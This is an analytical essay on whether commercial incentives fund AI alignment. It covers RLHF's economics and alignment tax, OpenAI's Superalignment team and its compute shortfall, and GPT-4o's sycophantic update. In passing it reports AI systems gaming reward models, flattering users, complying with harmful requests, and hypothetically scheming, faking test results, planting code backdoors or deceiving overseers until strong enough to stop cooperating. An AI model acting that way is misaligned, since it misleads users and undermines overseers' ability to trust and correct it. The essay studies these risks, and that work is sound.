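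Laufer and colleagues also found rules that help everyone in their model. Suppose the law requires the developer to reach a safety level of 0.5 and the specialist to raise it to 1. The finished product is then twice as safe as it would be without the rules, and revenue doubles. Each company spends 0.25 and makes a profit of 0.25, a third more than without the rules. A promise between the companies would not achieve this, because once the developer has done its part, the specialist earns more by doing less than it agreed. Both would therefore be better off asking for regulation, even though every improvement in safety already earns more revenue in this model.

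## RLHF: an alignment method that became a product

In Tsoy's model, companies pay for safety data because it makes their chatbots more profitable. Something similar has happened in practice with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. Researchers who worried about AI safety began developing it for large neural networks in 2017. By 2023 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were all using it to train their chatbots, although no law required it.

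### How the method works

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, which makes it fluent but doesn't teach it to do what users ask. When researchers asked GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it replied with three more requests for stories, as a web page might.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions. Contractors first wrote good answers to sample requests, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them, a step called supervised fine-tuning.

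The contractors then compared answers. For each request, they saw between four and nine answers written by the model and ranked them from best to worst, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs. A second model, the reward model, learned from these pairs to give each answer a score. For each pair, its training minimises the loss

−log σ(r(x, w) − r(x, l)).

Here x is the request, w is the answer the contractor preferred, l is the other answer and r is the score. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns a difference in scores into a probability. If the reward model scores the preferred answer 2 points higher, it gives the contractor's choice a probability of 88 per cent, and the loss is 0.13. If it scores that answer 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the average loss over all the pairs.

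Finally, the language model practises on new requests. The reward model scores each answer, so no person has to read it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The language model learns to maximise the average of

r(x, y) − β · log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)).

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the language model now gives answer y to request x, and π₀(y|x) is the same probability after supervised fine-tuning alone. The second term penalizes the language model for departing from that earlier version, and β (unrelated to the exponent in Tsoy's model) sets the size of the penalty. Without the penalty, the language model could learn to give strange answers that no contractor ranked and that the reward model overrates.

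Suppose the earlier model gives a curt answer 80 per cent of the time and a helpful one 20 per cent of the time, and the reward model scores the helpful one 2 points higher. The formula reaches its maximum when the odds of the helpful answer are multiplied by e^(2/β). The model then gives the helpful answer 29 per cent of the time with β = 4, 65 per cent with β = 1, and almost always with β = 0.2. A developer who lowers β therefore gets more of the answers that the reward model scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake.

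### From a simulated backflip to ChatGPT

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) made an older idea, learning from people's ratings, practical for large neural networks. The researchers, who included Dario Amodei, worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. They wanted a way to give machines goals that nobody can write down as a formula, such as cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. A robot that pursues a rough formula may score well on it and still not do what people want. The paper links this difficulty to concerns about misalignment between human values and the objectives of AI systems.

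In the experiments, contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and picked the better clip, which took three to five seconds a pair. The software never saw the game's score. It learned most of the tasks from between fifteen minutes and five hours of human feedback, and contractors had to judge less than 1 per cent of what it did. With about an hour of feedback, it learned new behaviours such as a backflip, for which the researchers did not know how to write a formula. Contractors had to keep giving feedback throughout training, or the software learned to exploit weaknesses in the reward model.

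Paul Christiano wanted to move on to language models straight away, and an OpenAI team finished its first such project in 2019. Anthropic was working on similar methods by 2021. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) found that training a model to rank answers worked much better than training it to imitate good ones, and that modest alignment measures did not harm the performance of large models.

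For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. They wrote example answers to about 13,000 requests and ranked answers to 33,000, and OpenAI used a further 31,000 requests for reinforcement learning. Most of the requests came from OpenAI customers trying earlier versions of the model.

The contractors preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. At equal size, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85 per cent of the time, or 71 per cent when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good answers. InstructGPT was also more truthful. In tasks such as summarising a document, it made up information 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3.

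In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained to hold conversations using a similar method. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January.

### What the alignment cost

Training the largest InstructGPT with RLHF took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2 per cent of the 3,640 used for the original training of GPT-3. (A petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion calculations a second for a day.) The smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, also outperformed a GPT-3 over a hundred times its size. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that more alignment work was a better investment than a larger model, at least for the kinds of request OpenAI's customers were making.

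There was also an alignment tax. After RLHF, the model did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests, including reading comprehension, French-to-English translation and choosing a sensible ending for a passage. To counter this, the researchers mixed some of GPT-3's original training, the prediction of ordinary text, into the reinforcement learning. This reduced the declines on every test, and InstructGPT overtook GPT-3 at choosing endings, but it still lagged on translation and reading comprehension. A heavier penalty for drifting worked less well. It greatly lowered the answers' scores from the reward model, and reading comprehension never fully recovered.

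Anthropic researchers found in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) that the alignment tax depended on model size. Small models did much worse on a wide range of tests after RLHF. Models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better than before when given no examples, and just as well when given examples. RLHF also improved the programming ability of models already trained on code. The paper calls these gains "alignment bonuses".

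### The case that alignment pays

These results suggest that companies will fund alignment because it pays. Safety researchers invented a method, it made the product much better for very little money, and every leading company adopted it. In the formula from the first section, the cost c(s) falls as the firm adds safety, at least up to a point. A firm that cares only about profit would then add safety up to that point, even if it bore none of the harm to its customers or anyone else.

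Companies have been willing to spend money on human feedback. Scale AI, which supplied some of the 40 contractors, grew so large that Meta paid about $14 billion for 49 per cent of it in June 2025. That price is a very loose measure of demand for alignment, because Scale also labels images for self-driving cars and the deal brought its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to Meta to run its AI work. A contractor who ranks two recipes or two pieces of code is also mostly making the product more useful, so counting all of that pay as spending on safety would probably overstate it.

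Human ratings are also no longer the only way to do this kind of training. *InstructionCP* (2024) describes several alternatives. One of them, direct preference optimisation, trains the language model on pairs of compared answers without first building a reward model. Another needs only a good-or-bad verdict on each answer. An AI model can also do the rating, following written principles. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) explains that this saves human labour and is meant to correct the tendency of RLHF-trained models to stay harmless by giving unhelpful answers.

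Researchers also use rewards that a program can check, such as whether code passes its tests. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) applies such rewards to safety. It first teaches a reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before answering, to consider safety in those steps. It then selects training examples of moderate difficulty and rewards the model on several checkable measures at once. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds artificial documents to the text from which the model first learns, and finds that this complements later training. Spending on contractors will therefore become a poorer guide to spending on alignment, since a company that replaces contractors with an AI model may be doing more alignment work for less money.

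### Who paid for the early work

In 2017 nobody was buying chatbots trained on human preferences. OpenAI was then a non-profit, and DeepMind could rely on Google's money. In an early 2023 defence of his work, Christiano recalled that most machine learning researchers had thought it impractical to train AI with expensive human judgements. He believed that the simplest plausible ways to align AI would all need such judgements, so he set out to show that they were affordable. He saw RLHF as a first step towards harder problems, for which he had in mind methods such as debate, where AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge a question too difficult to judge alone.

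The early money therefore came from organisations that could wait for a return and researchers who cared about safety. Customers contributed later, when their requests became training data for InstructGPT. But if companies would soon have invented RLHF on their own, the market still deserves some of the credit.

Christiano thinks markets would have produced RLHF without him. He argued that it was becoming more important commercially and that someone was bound to develop it once it mattered enough. He expected that John Schulman, the reinforcement learning specialist whose team he credits with ChatGPT, would have developed it or something equally good. His own work, in his view, made this happen sooner, which gave safety researchers a working method to study and improve. He guessed that all his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had sped up the arrival of powerful AI by perhaps a few days.

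Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, strongly disagreed. He believed that RLHF was almost the only important difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Microsoft and Google. He estimated that this led to roughly $10 billion of extra investment in AI. He also doubted that RLHF was inevitable. He pointed out that between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, no other lab focused on AI capabilities had set up its own RLHF training. Anthropic had, but many of its staff came from OpenAI.

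Part of the disagreement was about the size of the industry. Habryka assumed total AI investment of $200–500 billion in 2023, so his $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5 per cent. Christiano said he could probably accept that. He guessed that powerful AI would arrive one to four weeks later without the release of ChatGPT, while Habryka guessed eight to sixteen weeks.

Christiano and Habryka were arguing about whether RLHF had made the world safer, but their positions also bear on whether markets supply safety. RLHF would best support the claim that they do if it was very profitable and would have been developed without safety researchers. Christiano thought it would have been developed anyway, but in early 2023 he thought it was still not very important to companies' revenue. Habryka thought it was enormously valuable but that companies had been slow to see this. If Habryka is right, firms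 will adopt a profitable alignment method but may need someone else to discover it.

### What made ChatGPT a success

Christiano gave other reasons for ChatGPT's popularity. OpenAI had designed it as an assistant for ordinary people, whereas its earlier models were mainly for software developers. It was easy to try, and most people had not noticed how much language models had improved since 2020. He thought supervised fine-tuning on good conversations would have had a very similar effect. Another participant in the discussion believed people were mostly impressed by a convenient, free chat window.

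Two earlier OpenAI models allow some comparison between RLHF and supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations and highly rated answers. It trained text-davinci-003, released a few days before ChatGPT, with RLHF. Christiano thought the difference between them was real but modest. One user who had tested 002 in conversation found it unimpressive and thought ChatGPT was far better. But OpenAI may also have trained the two models on different data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of RLHF.

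Habryka found another example in February 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, became notorious for its hostility to users. The pseudonymous writer Gwern had guessed that Microsoft trained Sydney without RLHF, and Habryka took its behaviour as a sign that supervised fine-tuning could not produce a chatbot fit to sell. Another participant answered that Microsoft had done the supervised training badly. A third suggested that RLHF improves good answers only a little but does much more to prevent bad ones, which may decide whether a company dares to release a product.

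Ouyang and colleagues compared the two kinds of training more carefully. About 73 per cent of the time, contractors preferred InstructGPT to a model of the same size trained with supervised fine-tuning alone. This is hard to reconcile with the view that the two work almost equally well. However, 002 had a better kind of supervised training than that model, and contractors' preferences may not match what customers buy.

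The difference between the two methods matters less to the market-supply argument than it did to Habryka. Both align a model with users by training it on what people consider good answers, and companies paid for both. The argument is weaker if the chat window explains the product's success, because a company can offer one without aligning anything. But an untuned GPT-3 behind the same window would often have continued the user's text instead of answering it, so even if the window attracted users, they probably would not have stayed without the alignment.

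### A method that anyone could copy

Christiano and colleagues published their method in full, including the formula for the loss, and Ouyang and colleagues did the same for language models. Rivals paid neither group for the work. Researchers also took some of the knowledge with them when they changed companies, as when Dario Amodei left OpenAI to found Anthropic. So RLHF is a public good, and most of the companies that profit from it did not pay for its invention.

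Habryka remarked that few laboratories had developed RLHF before ChatGPT. This fits the usual pattern of underfunding, but the laboratories may not have realised what RLHF was worth. It is also uncertain whether RLHF spread because it was free. A technique this useful would probably have reached other companies eventually through hiring, even if OpenAI had kept it secret, though publication made it quicker and cheaper to adopt.

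A company can, however, keep the contractors' rankings to itself. If it pays people to compare answers to its own customers' requests, no competitor can train on the results without permission. Firms therefore have a much better reason to buy feedback than to invent the next method of using it, which may explain why a large industry grew up around the feedback only after the method was available for free.

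### Whose approval the model learns to win

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had aligned InstructGPT with the preferences of the contractors, who followed instructions from OpenAI's researchers and judged requests from OpenAI's customers. They also wrote that these customers do not represent everyone affected by language models, or even everyone who uses them. A customer might want a model that keeps people on a website for as long as possible, which isn't necessarily what those people want.

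During training, the contractors put helpfulness first, even when a request might be harmful. The resulting model usually did what users asked, even when that could lead to harm. When the researchers told it to produce toxic text, its output was much more toxic than GPT-3's. Earlier in the project, they had asked contractors to flag potentially harmful answers, but they stopped because this required too much guesswork about how people would use the text. In the first section's formula, InstructGPT lowered B, the harm to buyers, but did little to reduce T, the harm to everyone else.

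The researchers planned to train later models to refuse some requests, and commercial chatbots now normally do. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports a measurable tension between helpfulness and harmlessness, although larger reward models were better at judging both at once. The companies trained their models to refuse anyway, which is a point in their favour, but the 85 per cent preference for InstructGPT cannot explain why, since that model mostly lacked this protection.

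### Answers that people cannot judge

RLHF also depends on people being able to tell good answers from bad ones. The InstructGPT contractors generally skipped requests beyond their expertise, and they agreed with each other only about 73 per cent of the time on the rest. If a contractor misses a security hole in a clean-looking program, they will prefer that program to a clumsier one without the hole. The reward model then learns to score such programs highly, and the language model learns to write them. In the same way, a model can learn to flatter, as OpenAI's GPT-4o later did.

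More training does not help, because the language model gets better at exploiting the reward model's mistakes. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, complained that developers cannot run RLHF for long before the model learns to "game the reward model" (quoted in Willison, 2024). Rewards that a program can check partly avoid this problem, but Karpathy asked how anyone could objectively score a summary or a joke.

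Christiano never claimed that RLHF would solve this problem. He accepts that some bad answers look fine to people, and he worries about an AI that behaves well until it is strong enough to stop cooperating. He defended RLHF partly because it lets researchers create such failures in the laboratory and study them. Follow-up methods for hard-to-judge answers, such as debate, took longer to work. He had expected useful results with fairly small models, and later said his estimate of the required size was off by a factor of about a hundred.

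These methods would make AI safer in the cases where neither the rater nor the customer can see the difference. A company therefore has much less to gain from paying for them than it had from RLHF, whose benefits were obvious to anyone who typed in a question. Even so, OpenAI later set up a team called Superalignment to work on the problem.

### Can alignment have a negative cost?

Some researchers think that RLHF's success can be repeated. In September 2024, *The case for a negative alignment tax* argued that alignment can make a system more capable, so that a company would want it even if it cared nothing for safety. RLHF was its main example. According to the essay, GPT-4 is both more useful and better aligned than the same model before this training, and all the major laboratories use RLHF, probably because they have to in order to compete. The ideal would be a technique that removes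 the risk of catastrophe and improves performance so much that every company would have to use it. No such technique exists, according to the essay, and RLHF will probably not be enough for much more advanced systems.

AE Studio's *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI* makes a similar case to policymakers and investors, arguing that alignment research is probably essential for staying competitive. AE Studio does such research itself, so it has an obvious interest in persuading them.

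One of several objections from readers of the 2024 essay was that the tax can only be measured by separating the safety part of RLHF from the rest. If developers told raters to reward helpful answers and ignore whether they were harmless, the model would probably be no less capable, and many users would like it better because it refused less. The safety part would then carry a tax, hidden by the gains from the rest. The reply was that refusals are a small part of what RLHF changes in a model. This is true, but it supports the objection, because refusals are the part that protects strangers. InstructGPT was trained in nearly the way the objection describes. Its contractors put helpfulness first during training, and the model still beat GPT-3 easily.

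On LessWrong, another critic of *The case for a negative alignment tax* wrote that "useful" and "aligned" are almost the same measurement here, since an AI that ignores instructions is neither. As an example of a real alignment tax, the critic imagined a choice between an untuned model that sometimes writes professional code with a deliberate hidden back door and a tuned model that reliably writes beginner's code without one. A company that chose the tuned model would give up quality for safety, a trade-off that no laboratory faced when it adopted RLHF.

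A third objection was that RLHF makes matters worse by hiding failures. It teaches models to avoid actions that people recognise as bad, so good behaviour after training is little evidence that they will avoid bad actions people don't recognise. The same method can train an AI to remove spam or to write more convincing spam, and the critic thought writing it would be easier. The authors replied that without methods like RLHF, advanced models might tell anyone who asked how to make anthrax or bombs. This is the best argument that RLHF protects people who are not customers, though the protection again consists of refusals.

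A market can also be dangerous when the alignment tax is negative. One reader distinguished the average effect of alignment work on usefulness from the relative difficulty of building safe and dangerous versions of a very powerful AI. RLHF could improve every chatbot on sale, and the dangerous version could still be easier to build. The authors accepted this and said they were interested only in techniques that improve both safety and capability, which give even careless companies a reason to choose the safer design.

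Recent evidence on the size of the tax is mixed. *SAVeR$^2$* defines the safety tax as the drop in a model's reasoning performance after safety training, or zero if performance doesn't drop. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites research in which safety training weakened these models' reasoning, and other research in which training for reasoning made them less safe. Several groups have tried to reduce the loss, for example by not changing the parameters that matter most for reasoning. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that the studies measure different things and that nobody should assume a loss is unavoidable. So the gains Anthropic found in its larger models in 2022 were real, but they don't establish a general rule.

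Engineers already try to keep the alignment tax within limits. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises them to monitor the model's scores on standard tests during reinforcement learning and to stop when the scores fall unacceptably, typically by 2 to 5 per cent on a test of general knowledge. It also warns that lowering β reduces the tax but may make the model less safe. A company under pressure from competitors can set its own limit without disclosing it.

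*Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, by Jan Leike, who helped lead the InstructGPT project, defines these taxes as lost performance, the expense of the work, and the time it adds before release. For InstructGPT, the lost performance was small and the expense was modest, but the paper does not give the delay. Leike argues that companies in a very competitive market cannot accept large alignment taxes, and Ouyang and colleagues likewise expected that a technique with a high tax might not be adopted. *Alignment Pretraining* advises researchers who want companies to use their techniques to design ones that fit easily into existing training.

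RLHF is weaker evidence that markets will supply safety than it first appears. If companies mainly adopt techniques that cost them little, the techniques in use will look cheap or profitable, no matter how many valuable ones were too expensive. The adoption of RLHF shows that at least one important alignment method was cheap or profitable enough for companies to use. To find out how much safety the market fails to supply, one has to look at the methods that were not.

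## OpenAI's Superalignment team: research without a buyer

OpenAI's Superalignment team worked on how to control superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, a problem no customer had yet run into. OpenAI announced the team on 5 July 2023 and put its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike, in charge. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company said it aimed to solve the problem within four years and would devote to it 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured so far. It thought superintelligence could arrive within the decade and might lead to human extinction. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024.

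### What the team was for

OpenAI expected RLHF to fail on AI systems much smarter than people, because people cannot reliably judge the work of such systems. The team therefore planned to build an AI about as good at alignment research as a human researcher, then use large amounts of computing power to let it do most of the remaining work.

The team would first need to know that it could trust this artificial researcher. It planned to use AI models to help people evaluate other models' answers, and to study whether a model trained on tasks people can check also behaves well on tasks they can't. It would automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of it in a model's internal workings. Finally, it would deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether its methods could detect them.

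In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, much as people might one day have to supervise a superintelligence. Nobody could sell this research to customers. Users noticed the benefits of RLHF at once, but a method for catching an AI that deceives its supervisors would not have fixed anything they were complaining about in 2023. OpenAI also promised to share the results widely and said that making other companies' models safer was an important part of the work, so even complete success would have given it little advantage over rivals.

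### The missing computing power

Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in the same week. Leike wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024) and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". He ended his posts by telling the remaining staff that he was counting on them to change the company's culture (Goldman, 2024).

OpenAI reassigned the roughly 25 people still on the team. It described this as integrating the group more deeply across its research, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist's Exit* (2024). The company told Axios that the change had begun "weeks ago" (*OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands*, 2024).

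Four days later Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited half a dozen people familiar with the team who said its computing budget never came close to the promised 20 per cent. They said OpenAI set each team's budget every quarter, and managers routinely turned down Superalignment's requests for more in between. One source said this stopped the team from trying its more ambitious ideas. All the sources were anonymous because they feared for their jobs or their shares in the company, but their accounts agree with what Leike had written under his own name.

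Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends on how the pledge is read. One source told Kahn that nobody had explained to the team how to count the 20 per cent. It could have meant 5 per cent a year for four years, or 1 to 2 per cent a year for three years and the bulk in the fourth, in which case OpenAI still had time to deliver. The pledge was also for a share of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so if the company's total tripled, the same amount would be less than 7 per cent of the new total. OpenAI had pledged the computing power to the problem as a whole and expected many teams to contribute, so it could have argued that their work counted too. It did not respond to Kahn's questions.

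Most of Kahn's sources who discussed the timing said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its budget. Another source said the problem had existed from the start. If the majority is right, office politics partly explains the shortage, and the case is weaker evidence about commercial pressure. But a team whose work brings in customers seldom needs a protector on the board, because the sales department will argue for its budget.

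Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike on X, and Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns* has the full text. They thanked him, pointed to the work done to release GPT-4 safely, and wrote that "the future is going to be harder than the past". They expected to need a lot of basic work, including ways for people to supervise AI on tasks too hard for them to judge, and accepted that this might delay releases. They did not mention computing power or the 20 per cent.

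Kahn read the reply as a shift towards testing the models OpenAI was building and away from theoretical work on future ones. That may be a sensible way to do research, because tests on a real model can prove a theory wrong. It is also the kind of safety work a company needs before it can sell its next product. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI as capable as a person) were still at the company by August.

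### A method that no firm will fund alone

Even a company full of people worried about AI may decline to pay for research like this. Suppose a safety method costs $10 million to develop and is worth $4 million to each of five firms. A firm that pays for it alone loses $6 million, so none does, even though the method would be worth $20 million to the five together. They could share the cost, but any firm that doesn't contribute gets the method free once the others publish it.

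| Firms sharing the cost | Each payer's net gain | Gain of each firm that does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6 | 4 |
| 2 | −1 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 4 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 5 | 2 | – |

The project is worthwhile for the firms that pay if at least three of the five do. If two convincingly refuse, the other three might still go ahead. But each firm would much rather be one of the two that get the method without paying for it, so all five have a reason to hold out, and nothing gets built while they do.

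Two changes to the example make the market look better. If one firm is so large that the method is worth 12 to it, it will pay the full cost and the others will benefit for free. This is plausible with so few frontier developers, and OpenAI may have seen itself this way in 2023. The inventor could also keep the method secret and license it. Charging each of the four rivals 3 would bring in 12, which together with the inventor's own benefit of 4 more than covers the cost. However, the rivals would have to believe that the method prevents accidents that have not happened yet, and any rival that declined would keep running its AI without it.

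Delay reduces the incentive to fund the research. If firms want a return of 15 per cent a year, a gain of 20 that arrives in ten years is worth only about 4.9 today. That is less than the cost of 10, so even five firms with a perfect agreement would turn the project down. But OpenAI had set a deadline of four years, and a gain of 20 in four years is worth about 11.4 today, so the wait alone should not have ruled the research out. The risk of failure might have, because with a 50 per cent chance of success the expected gain is worth only 5.7 today.

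These sums leave out the public, so sparing everyone else a loss of 100 would not change any firm's calculation. Liability does little to correct this, because even if a company has to pay for the accidents it causes, nobody pays it when its research prevents accidents at a competitor.

### Would the need to deploy pay for it?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later contributed to the Superalignment team, made the best argument that companies would fund such research anyway. In *Want to win the AGI race?*, published in March 2023, he told developers to solve alignment even if they only wanted to beat their competitors or China. He doubted that anyone would let them deploy a system that many people believed had a 10 per cent chance of destroying humanity. He expected frightening demonstrations as AI grew more powerful, and thought the press, employees, boards and the national security establishment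 would take notice. A company would then be unable to use its AI unless it could show convincingly that the system was safe.

Aschenbrenner compared this with covid, which the United States seemed to ignore in February 2020, a few weeks before it locked down. He granted that the response to covid was clumsy and expected the response to AGI to be a "dumpster-fire". But a clumsy response might well be too cautious, which would make a convincing safety method worth even more. Even if a developer had only a 50 per cent chance of needing such a method to deploy its model, the method would be very valuable to it. He also thought the argument held without any fear of extinction, since businesses could not use a future model throughout the economy if it might break the law.

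Readers on two web forums agreed with much of this but doubted the conclusion. One critic replied that commercial pressure leads companies to build systems that appear to do what users want. That pressure would prevent more embarrassments like Microsoft's hostile Bing chatbot, but it would do little for research on an AI that deliberately deceives its overseers. Work that helps sales is also the least likely to lack funding. The critic feared that if everyone concentrated on it, developers would assume their systems were safe because the visible faults were gone.

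A defender answered that Aschenbrenner expected governments, campaigners and perhaps industry standards, rather than consumers, to block an unsafe model, using tests much harder to fool than an ordinary customer. This is a fair reading, and it makes the essay awkward support for the argument that markets will supply safety without mandates. Aschenbrenner expected companies to pay for alignment because somebody would otherwise stop them from deploying, and he cited polls in which a majority wanted AI regulated as the US Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. If companies invest in alignment because they expect a mandate, ruling out mandates removes a reason to invest.

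The plan also needs governments to do their part well. Another reader pointed out that policymakers would have to listen to the right experts and have the power to act on their advice. This reader thought that good rules for deployment would be hard to achieve, and that good rules for development, which would eventually be necessary, would be much harder.

In a separate discussion, one participant argued that ordinary demand might produce more safety work than the critics think. AI companies hope to earn most of their money from agents that do office work for other businesses, and those businesses have good reason to fear agents that scheme, meaning that they pretend to cooperate while pursuing their own aims. The participant added that alignment has received so little research that progress there may be cheaper than another improvement in performance. An opponent thought a company would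 still get more for its money by making the model cheaper or more capable. Buyers will pay to get rid of scheming if it first appears in small ways they can catch, such as an agent faking its test results. But if an agent behaves perfectly until it can do serious damage, they will see no problem until then.

### What developers fund now

This kind of research continued after OpenAI's decision in 2024. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks to carry it on, so a competitor was willing to pay for what OpenAI had cut back. Anthropic still has a team working on alignment science. OpenAI now employs about 200 people on safety, according to *Safety's rounding error*, which summarizes a March 2026 count by the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson. That is eight times the size of the Superalignment team when it closed, though the larger number certainly includes other kinds of work.

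In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) called investment in safety jobs a "rounding error" compared with the money spent on making AI more powerful. She counted roughly 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 per cent. *Safety's rounding error* objects that the count leaves "safety" undefined. Researching how to control a superintelligence is a very different job from removing abusive accounts, which a company needs to do to keep its customers.

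Other counts have the same problem. An informal count from 2025 found about 600 people working full-time on technical AI safety at some 70 organisations worldwide. It listed 30 at Google DeepMind, but a reader said the true number there was above 40.

Job openings give some idea of what companies consider urgent. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, found that sales and related work rose in a year from 17 to 31 per cent of open positions at Anthropic and from 18 to 28 per cent at OpenAI. These figures cover advertised positions, not staff, so they aren't directly comparable with Olson's 3.4 per cent, but they do show that both companies were expanding quickly in the departments that bring in revenue.

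OpenAI's publication record gives a more favorable picture. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) compares the share of each developer's published research that concerns safety, and finds that OpenAI does better than its reputation suggests and is improving. The differences between the companies are too uncertain to rank them confidently, partly because the analysis uses a list of papers for Google DeepMind but website posts for OpenAI and Anthropic. A developer may also leave its most useful safety work unpublished. Aschenbrenner wondered in a footnote whether alignment techniques would become trade secrets if they grew valuable enough. If that happens, safety's share of a developer's publications could fall even as its investment in safety rises.

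OpenAI has also funded safety research outside the company. It gave $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, an international fund run by the UK government's AI Security Institute, on the grounds that no single organisation can make AGI safe. This is roughly the arrangement that the five-firm example supports, with a government body collecting contributions for research that everyone can use. It is encouraging that OpenAI contributed without being legally required to. But OpenAI also wrote that its grant helped make the fund one of the largest dedicated to independent alignment research, which suggests that the field is small if $7.5 million makes that much difference.

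The companies' spending has not yet solved the problem that OpenAI gave the Superalignment team. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies in July. Six failed on existential safety, meaning protection against threats to humanity's survival, and the best grade was a D+, compared with a B+ for sharing information. The institute campaigns against such threats, so it may grade strictly. But Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and has no obvious reason to belittle his employer's work, wrote in September that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

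In the same week, OpenAI was presenting systems so capable that its leaders spoke of the arrival of AGI. So far, companies have been able to release stronger and stronger models without the convincing solution that Aschenbrenner thought society would demand. He was writing about systems more powerful than people, so the demand may still come.

Developers do not publish the share of computing power they give to problems their customers cannot see, which is the figure that would best settle the argument. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists computing resources among the major gaps in what AI companies disclose. The companies' average score on a transparency index rose from 37 to 58 between 2023 and 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. OpenAI's 20 per cent pledge was unusual because it gave outsiders a number to check. Even then, they learned how little the team had received only because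 Leike complained in public and a few people talked to a reporter.

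## GPT-4o: when users prefer the worse behaviour

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and it began to praise weak ideas, agree with users' doubts and encourage their anger. Researchers call this kind of flattery or excessive agreement sycophancy. The Superalignment team had studied dangers that no customer had met, but any of ChatGPT's about 500 million weekly users could see this fault, so the case is a fair test of whether buyers want safe behaviour and can recognise it. In OpenAI's trials, users liked the update.

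### How the update reached users

OpenAI explained the episode twice, most fully in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025). During reinforcement learning, the company combines reward signals for whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour. The weight given to each signal shapes how the model behaves.

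The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

Individually harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, while users' ratings score the flattering answer 2 points higher. The model learns from a weighted average of the two scores. Before this training, it gives each answer half the time, and β, which sets the penalty for drifting from the starting model in the RLHF formula, is 0.25.

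| Weight on users' ratings | Lead of the candid answer | How often the model flatters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 17% |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 40% |
| 0.4 | −0.2 | 69% |

Suppose two teams each propose adding 0.1 to the weight on ratings. If each team tests only its own change, both will find that the model is still candid most of the time. With both changes, the model flatters in more than two thirds of its answers.

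The finished update generally did well on OpenAI's automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who talk to each model before launch said that it "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although people at OpenAI had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users.

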